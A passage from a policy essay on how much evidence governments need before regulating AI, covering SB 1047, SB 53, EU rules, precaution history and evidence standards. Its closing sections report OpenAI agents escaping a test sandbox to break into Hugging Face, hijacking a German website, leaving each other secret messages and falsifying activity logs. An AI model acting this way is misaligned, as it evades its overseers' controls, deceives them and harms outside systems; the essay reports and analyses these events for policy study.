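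That limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit, and would fall to about 33 percent if success added only 20 years of life. The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial, and when Bostrom allows for delay, waiting a few years is often best. An earlier launch is favored if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Bostrom leaves out future generations, but notes that counting them can in theory justify very long delays.

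### Problems with the calculation

Some of the numbers may be impossible to estimate. In a decision under ignorance, p may be a guess about the wrong event. Even for a long-discussed harm, estimates vary widely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, but they fall on both sides of a break-even point like 12 percent.

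An official can still use the calculation in such cases by working backward and asking how high the probability of harm would have to be to justify the rule. If all plausible estimates fall on the same side of this break-even point, the official can decide without settling on one. If they fall on both sides, as they do here, the decision depends on p, and the official can look for ways to make a mistake less damaging.

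An early ban can also prevent people from learning that it was unnecessary. The formula for acting assumes that if the tutors are harmless, the government will find out and repeal the rule. But if no school can use them, there may be nothing to study. Suppose repeal would recover half the rule's cost, but the government has only a 20 percent chance of discovering its mistake. The expected cost of acting then rises from 5.5 to 9.1, and waiting again has the lower expected cost. Letting a few schools keep using the tutors under observation would improve the chance of discovery but expose some children to possible harm.

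Catastrophic harm raises a different problem, because H can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If H is 20,000 instead of 200, the original rule is worth its cost even when the chance of harm is only about 1 in 400. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* concludes that a planner acting for society's benefit would give up a much larger share of current consumption to deal with existential risks from AI. That may well be right, but the same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution against a terrible enough outcome, however weak the evidence.

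A huge H also makes mistakes in the rule much more serious. If an early rule raised the chance of that catastrophe by just 0.1 percentage points, the cost of acting would rise by 20, twice the rule's direct cost. Gan describes how this could happen if safety research achieves nothing, because slower development would then expose people to dangerous models for longer. In that case, cutting the share of computing power used to improve AI from 50 to 7.7 percent, one policy in Gan's scenario, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An official who fears a catastrophe therefore needs evidence both that the danger is real and about what the rule would do.

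## Choosing how much evidence to require

People who want good evidence before a government restricts AI often call for "evidence-based AI policy". Almost everyone likes the phrase, but people disagree about what a government may do while the evidence is still poor. This disagreement sharpened in 2024 over a California bill.

### The veto of SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, covered developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required them to be able to turn off models they directly controlled and to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Supporters wanted to prevent catastrophes that had not happened yet. Several members of Congress opposed the bill,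 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science," so people often cite the veto as a demand for proof of harm. But he also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails".

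Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by how much money and computing power went into them. He argued that it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial but miss a small, specialized model doing something dangerous, so the public might feel safer than it was. He was demanding evidence about the remedy, which a government can reasonably do even when it accepts that the danger is real. He was much vaguer about what evidence would have satisfied him, asking for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems without explaining what that was. California has since enacted a narrower law built around disclosure.

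### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The 17 researchers argue that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because a major law based on a poor understanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They note, for example, that no solid evidence supports the computing-power thresholds in the European Union's and the Biden administration's rules, and such thresholds could become entrenched.

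The high standard applies only to highly committal policy. The same paper favors more transparency, suggests a registry of capable models, and calls for an early warning system as soon as possible, because much riskier models may appear in the near future. But it doesn't define "highly committal", so a legislator can't tell whether a duty to submit a safety plan would need strong evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues want research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock and a dozen websites do too, restricting the chatbot achieves little. The laboratory trial that gave all participants internet access but only half of them AI tested marginal risk. The choice of baseline matters because, if testers compare each new model only with the one before it, each increase in risk can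 look small even as the total becomes large.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sets a higher standard. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as computer worms did in the early years of the internet. If AI doubled the amount of ordinary fraud, the increase would count as marginal risk in Bommasani's sense but might not in Casado's, because fraud is old and already illegal.

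The best argument for Casado's bar is that AI is already subject to rules for computer systems, which lawmakers have adapted over decades. New rules can waste effort or weaken security, as Casado thinks backdoors in encryption would. He also cites fears that did not come true. Many people considered OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but by the time Casado made his argument, companies had sold far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Others feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but Casado had seen no meaningful example.

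These fears do look exaggerated, but the GPT-2 case is weak evidence against precaution. OpenAI held back the full model for about nine months in 2019 and then published it, so the mistake, if it was one, did little damage. Casado's claim that models had barely affected security looks weaker since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. He told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he "should be a voice" in the debate without driving it. On his firm a16z's podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he now argues for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. That works for fraud, where police can pursue the offender afterwards, but less well for a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

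Daniel Castro made a more recent argument for high standards in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026). He argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI have no empirical basis. There are no past cases of extermination by AI from which to calculate a frequency, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability. AI would also have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but there is little evidence that all of it will happen in the real world.

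Castro compares this to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the planet. Physicists could answer that fear with evidence, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI developers have no such natural experiment, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Castro is right that a frightening story isn't evidence of a high probability, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make the probability low. He still supports tests of dangerous capabilities, better containment and a national effort to use AI for cyber defense.

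### Bias in the available evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of AI's risks. A government that acts only on this evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

Companies choose what evidence of AI risks to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile and threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and organizational choices that led to it, which would have helped other researchers. Companies also have a reason not to produce such evidence. Lawyers commonly warn employees against describing dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

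Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. It's fairly simple to detect a model that insults an ethnic group and to train it to stop. After this training, models still associate groups with different words and ideas in ways that are harder to notice. Researchers who design tests in the West tend to look for bias about race and gender, and may overlook caste and religious conflict in India. One review found that many benchmarks of a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general capability.

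Harms without a precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings. The nine flights were evidence that the shuttle usually survived, but not that it would survive a launch on an unusually cold morning.

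Finally, companies that regulation would affect conduct or fund much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high standard of evidence had industry positions that their article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing, but did not name them. Such interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

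Some of these biases can exaggerate the danger. An experiment that provokes a model into misbehaving in an artificial setting may attract more attention than thousands of uneventful uses. But a lack of evidence should reassure an official only if someone with enough access has looked for the harm, using a method that would probably have found it.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also distrust demands for proof because of who has made them before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies, among others, promoted doubtful research and told the public there was not enough evidence to act. To show how familiar the language is, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart: one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and one from a scientist who argued against climate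 action in 1990. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign of delay before turning against it, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The similarity shows that people who want delay find this language useful, but not that everyone who uses it is wrong. A careful scientist facing real uncertainty would say much the same. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the uncertainty about smoking in 1965 was mostly manufactured. There is no comparable body of research on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

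Some AI executives have also warned that their technology could cause human extinction, whereas tobacco executives gave no such warning about cigarettes. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and in 2026 all three backed a slower pace of development. Some critics suspect that talk of danger protects established companies by making it harder for new ones to compete. If so, companies could have a commercial interest in exaggerating a risk as well as in hiding it.

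The comparison is strongest on access to information, since AI companies, like tobacco companies, know things about their products that the public doesn't. This suggests that a fair test of anyone who calls the evidence too weak for a restriction is whether they support measures to improve it. Bommasani and colleagues pass this test because they favor monitoring and more disclosure, but an industry group fails it if it opposes restrictions for lack of evidence and also opposes reporting requirements.

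### Process regulation and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues argue that the effect of weak evidence on the case for regulation depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, although other considerations may outweigh it. But it is a reason to pass a process rule, which can produce the missing evidence.

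"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments identify and study AI risks. For example, governments could set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Governments could take these measures without knowing which risk will turn out to be the serious one.

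The distinction affects how much harm a badly chosen threshold can do. Newsom and Bommasani both had good reason to doubt that computing power reliably measures danger. A badly chosen number can block a useful product if the threshold decides which models a company may release. Casper and colleagues point out that if the threshold only decides who has to register, the same error causes some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible compared with the risks.

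They also answer two objections. The first is that 15 requirements would be too great a burden. They reply that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. This is persuasive for those three companies. It gives little reason to think that a university laboratory or a company with ten employees could meet the same requirements, so the reply depends on exempting small developers or asking less of them.

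The other objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues agree that they can, but argue that this would happen because the new information had persuaded policymakers. A democracy should not need protection from facts about the products its people use. This reply deals well with the fear of information but less well with the fear of bureaucracy, since an agency that collects reports also acquires staff, a budget and habits, and may look for more to do even if the reports are reassuring.

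SB 1047 shows that process rules and substantive rules can be hard to tell apart. A duty to submit a safety plan is a process rule, but a duty to be able to turn a model off is partly substantive because it rules out designs that nobody can turn off. Casper and colleagues would only require developers to document whether they have shutdown procedures. Liability is even harder to classify. It doesn't forbid anything, but a company that fears a large judgment may decide not to release a model.

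A process rule can also amount to a ban for some developers. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor how people use its models. OpenAI can monitor the models it runs on its own computers, but a developer that publishes its weights can't see how people use them on theirs. Unless the law made an exception, it would in effect prohibit open-weight models. A two-week delay before release is a substantive rule, but it burdens developers little and ends automatically.

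Officials should therefore ask how burdensome a rule would be and how hard it would be to undo, whatever its category. The phrase "highly committal" describes these criteria better than "substantive" does. But Casper and colleagues are right that ignorance strengthens the case for some rules and weakens it for others, and people who call for evidence-based policy often miss this.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In July 2025 all 17 researchers, with three new co-authors, recommended that governments require major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. They acknowledged that industries such as tobacco had sometimes used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and this time they disclosed several of their own business interests. *The California Report on Frontier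 AI Policy*, which some of the same people prepared for Newsom after the veto, treats modeling and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. People on both sides would now accept compulsory disclosure based on little evidence, but they still disagree about how much more evidence a government needs before it stops a release.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rely less on predicting which AI systems will be dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to arrive. They recommend that governments work to reduce uncertainty and protect people from catastrophe mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that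 drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Many resilience measures are useful without a forecast of what AI will do. Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop dangerous orders by screening them properly, whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is safer from both AI agents and human criminals. These measures have value even if the feared AI attack never comes, which is close to what Collingridge meant by insensitivity to error.

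In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a government should have to meet a higher standard of evidence for more "extraordinary" interventions. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses American controls on encryption software as a warning. The government restricted exports, proposed backdoors and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

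The request to pause cryptographic research in 2026 meets all three criteria. Nobody had yet suffered harm, the companies were not the attackers, and the government made the request in secret. On this view, the request needed strong justification, and repairing the vulnerable systems should have come first. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare.

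They oppose keeping dangerous capabilities scarce for longer. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they expect open models to catch up within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would need to restrict open-weight models, license new releases, and tighten the rules as the technology spread. In a slide presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that scarcity makes the shock more sudden when the capability gets out.

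### Speed, reversibility and changes of mind

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganize work around them. They don't extend this to misuse, where the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. The second is that people can recover from the harm and learn from it, as they did after the early computer worms. This is reasonable for most attacks on computers but would be a poor assumption for an engineered pandemic, so they want to block the steps between a plan and a weapon.

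Their own account of American politics raises a more immediate problem. Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the federal government is bad at both, with an "underwhelming" record so far. If a government chooses resilience over restrictions and then doesn't fund it, the public is left without the protection of either.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, disputes the assumption about speed. The group denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that strict limits will hold back its progress, and it objects to classifying some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. People who expect rapid change can still agree with parts of the resilience program. LawAI, a legal research group, sees a real possibility that AI will transform society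 within ten years, and argues for keeping the government's options open because nobody knows what such AI will be able to do.

Narayanan has since qualified the original view. In his July talk to an AI conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, with too few points where people can intervene, could undermine human control. He called it a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. This changes his emphasis, because it identifies something to regulate before it has happened. He doesn't think such a loop is close, and expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI does nearly all the separate tasks.

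In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects, and say that resilience "must become central". But they also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, for early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Bommasani, who led the writing of the 2024 call for strong evidence, now works with Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading advocates of resilience, and all three want better measurements.

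*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a Chartered Engineer writing under a pseudonym, makes a similar proposal. It also warns that an early restriction can stop people from learning whether it was needed, and adds that engineers may build the restriction into technical systems, where it can be harder to remove than the law itself. The essay recommends an observatory instead of such rules. Its expert staff would examine how people use a technology and collect reports of accidents and near misses, and it would have a direct route to authorities that could quickly change a system or restrict a use.

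This plan assumes that harms give some warning and that authorities can act faster than the harms spread. The hope is that tests and near misses will allow action before anyone suffers. The evaluation gap makes that uncertain, and once a model's weights are published, authorities could change little. The plan also needs more law than its tone suggests. An observatory can't count on seeing companies' data unless they are compelled to share it, and compelling them is process regulation. A body that can restrict a use within days needs its powers in advance. The essay dates from October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident did not persuade its author that broader rules were necessary.

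### The record of false alarms and missed hazards

Casado and Castro cite past false alarms, while Casper and colleagues cite missed hazards. Examples of both are easy to find, but an official choosing a standard of evidence would want to know how often each mistake happens and how much damage it does.

The best-known attempt to learn from such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Most of its case studies are missed hazards, where nobody took preventive action despite early warnings. The first volume's cases include asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight. The instruction was sensible, but the agency had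 picked the cases knowing how they ended. It also looked for false alarms and found none strong enough to include.

The Y2K bug, a fault that people feared would stop computers at the start of 2000, was one candidate for later study. It shows why false alarms are hard to identify. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs and very little went wrong, but that could be because the repairs worked or because the danger had been exaggerated.

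The researchers tried to fill the gap in the second volume. According to Irish Environment, they examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged that a government took needless and expensive precautions against a harm that never appeared. They found only four false alarms: the reactions to southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), saccharin, food irradiation and the 1976 outbreak of swine flu in the United States. The Nature Institute quotes the study's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced", and the agency called precaution "nearly always beneficial" in an announcement carried by PreventionWeb.

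The study's 88 cases are a collection of complaints, and critics don't complain about every unnecessary rule, so the study can't establish a 95 percent success rate for precaution. To find a success rate, researchers would need a fair sample of all precautionary rules, including obscure ones that nobody has written about. The other 84 cases weren't all real dangers either. In some, the evidence was still unsettled, and in others no government had regulated anything.

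A review published by Cambridge Network criticizes the definition of a false alarm. A case counted only if it had led to preventive regulation and the researchers had high confidence that the risk was low. They judged that confidence themselves, on a scale where "high" meant 67 to 95 percent. A groundless scare that led to no regulation could not count, even if it badly damaged a company's sales. The review also calls the agency an "organisation with a mission" because of its links to environmental groups. Those links, like AI researchers' ties to industry, are a reason to check the work, but the objection to the definition is just as strong without them.

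Any such count is likely to include too few false alarms. A missed hazard eventually produces victims, whom researchers can find, but a needless ban may leave them nothing to study, and inventions that companies abandon are even harder to trace. Some missed hazards also stay hidden, as the harm from lead did for decades, so the true ratio of false alarms to missed hazards could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

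The agency's study does support the narrower conclusion that lists of famous false alarms are unreliable. An official who hears that people once panicked about a harmless technology should check whether it was in fact harmless and whether anyone restricted it. The missed hazards in the two volumes also did severe damage. Asbestos caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from one cancer alone, while the alarm over corn blight led farmers to plant too much corn. But the agency chose its missed hazards partly because they were serious, so the contrast is weak evidence about the average case.

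Environmental cases may also be a poor guide to AI. Many involve a substance that builds up in bodies or the environment, so waiting makes the damage harder to repair. Encryption controls were a response to a false alarm about software, and much of their harm would have been banking and commerce that never developed. Generalizing from that one case would be equally wrong. Officials have good historical reasons to take seriously the risks of both acting on a false alarm and waiting too long, but they can't reliably estimate from past cases how often either error occurs.

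### Matching the standard to the measure

Without such a rate, one standard of proof for all AI regulation makes little sense. The standard can depend instead on how bad the harm would be and how hard the measure would be to undo. Three levels of evidence are enough for most decisions:

- **A credible mechanism** means that independent experts can explain how the harm would happen and no good evidence rules it out.
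- **Supporting evidence** means that tests, near misses or close precedents show that important steps in the mechanism really work.
- **Strong evidence** means that independent studies agree that AI adds substantially to the harm, and there is good reason to think that the measure would reduce it.

Developers know most about their own models and profit from releasing them, so it is reasonable to ask them for test results and incident records that outsiders can check. They should not have to prove that a model can never do harm, because nobody could. The government should explain why it expects its measure to work, and Newsom found SB 1047 weak on this point.

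By these standards, a credible mechanism would have been enough to justify requiring the safety plans in that bill. The requirement to be able to turn a model off would have needed stronger evidence if it ruled out useful designs. In the encryption case, the companies had found actual weaknesses. This is supporting evidence of a severe danger, and it justifies briefly restricting access to the results. A lasting ban on the research would need much better evidence, especially evidence that foreign researchers would not make the same discoveries anyway.

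The boundaries in the table are matters of judgment, and a cheap measure can become expensive if it applies to thousands of small developers. In the table, measures against catastrophic harm require less evidence that the danger is real, because nobody can wait for the harm to occur, but they still require evidence about the measures themselves.

| Measure | Limited harm that people can repair | Severe harm that people can largely repair | Catastrophic or permanent harm |
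|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo, such as reporting incidents | Credible mechanism | Credible mechanism | Credible mechanism |
| Costly but temporary, such as delaying a release for three months | Strong evidence | Supporting evidence | Credible mechanism, and a reason to expect the delay to help |
| Costly and hard to undo, such as a permanent ban | Strong evidence, and no milder measure that would work | Strong evidence | Supporting evidence of the danger, and good evidence that the measure would reduce it |

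## Rules that produce evidence

A credible mechanism of harm is enough to justify reporting rules. These rules can shrink the evidence dilemma by making developers share evidence while governments hold off on stronger rules. In the school example, they would raise q, the chance that convincing evidence arrives in time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents California's main AI safety law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma in this way. The state trusts companies to manage their own risks, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it.

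How much such a rule raises q depends on what developers have to report, how soon, and whether anyone can act on it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test.

### What officials need to find out

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, which provide different kinds of information. Registration would let a government know which advanced models exist, including those that a company uses only internally. Developers would also report each model's size and intended uses, and how much computing power they have.

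Risk assessments show what a developer thinks could go wrong. Developers would also have to explain how they reduce the risks and protect their models' weights, and whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. Outside testers can then check whether the developer is right. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. In a lawsuit, a court could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, and a company that took less care than the rest of the industry could be held liable.

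Whistleblower protection helps reveal what employees know but their company has not disclosed. Incident reports, regular monitoring after release, and labels on AI-generated content help with the evaluation gap because they provide information about real use. Finally, governments need institutes with the expertise to interpret all this information.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked which of these measures seven jurisdictions had adopted. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, although its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. China and South Korea had fully adopted three each. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only a government AI institute, and Brazil's measures were all still proposals. Courts could not compare developers' documents in any of the seven.

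Since then, American states have done more than Congress to change the rules. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The table compares SB 53 with the European rules for the most powerful models, as both stood in late 2026.

| What officials need to know | Measures that would help | SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | Registration, basic facts, computing power | Basic facts when a model is released, but no registration | Developers notify the European Commission and document each model |
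| What could go wrong | Risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, security measures, shutdown procedures | Published safety framework and summaries of assessments | Developers assess and reduce major risks and secure the model |
| Whether the developer is right | Outside assessments, access to documents, comparison in court | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Outside evaluation under a voluntary code, with exceptions; the Commission can demand documents |
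| What employees know | Whistleblower protection | Special protection for staff who handle the gravest risks | Protection under general whistleblower law |
| What happens in use | Monitoring, incident reports, labels | Incident reports, mostly after serious harm | Incident reports, and monitoring under the code |
| What the evidence means | Government AI institutes | An emergency agency receives the reports | A specialized AI Office |

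### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so university laboratories and small companies have fewer obligations.

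A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment of models it uses internally, normally every three months.

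The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk counts only if it comes from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count, so the definition includes a version of the marginal risk test. Because the law covers only catastrophic incidents, it does not require companies to give the state evidence about slower harms, such as children learning less.

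The special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the most serious incidents. If one of them shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers on other teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the penalty applies to. Only the attorney general can sue. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

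In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September the group said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). These are only accusations, but nobody outside the company could have made them if it had not published its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly committee responsible for California's AI safety law, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it.

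### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it produced no evidence in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the act close to SB 53, but *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, identifies several differences.

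Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts with the state. This is close to a registration requirement, but for companies instead of models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, will receive the reports and can write detailed rules. Large developers will pay for the office. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

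The duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2025, though the EU has moved to delay other parts of the law. Every developer that sells such a model in Europe must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce major risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

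The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. When signatories release one of their most powerful models, they give the AI Office a report on its risks. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type.

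The European rules require more evidence than California's and carry much larger fines. But most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, and the public sees little of it.

### The dispute over federal law

California and New York may not be able to keep these laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers both states' laws likely targets. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House of Representatives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic,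 xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

Those audits would fill a gap in SB 53, so replacing state laws with a federal one need not leave the government with less evidence, but it would if the state laws were suspended and the audits were then not carried out. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. The wider dispute continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

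### The Hugging Face break-in under California law

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and that it had switched off their usual protections against hacking to measure their abilities.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the break-in had counted as one, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than August 5. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which had happened. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke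 it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how this applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. The wording supports them, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke the models into evading its controls. They still doubted that the incident was reportable, because the public information didn't reveal whether the models had hidden what they were doing, and it would be hard to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

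Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later, METR's investigators published their account, which described agents that had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The account is much better evidence of deception than anything the public had at the time of the hearing, though it doesn't settle the legal question. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on already having it.

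Even if the law had applied, the public would have learned very little from it. The law requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. The emergency office will summarize them annually, without naming companies, starting in January 2027.

The public learned about the break-in from Hugging Face, OpenAI's statements and the investigators OpenAI let in. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI disclosed in an August technical report that the behavior had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. SB 53 also did not cover an earlier incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, and it became public only when Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later.

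State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. An audit might have found the warning signs in May, but only if the auditors had looked in the right place at the right time. Two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets.

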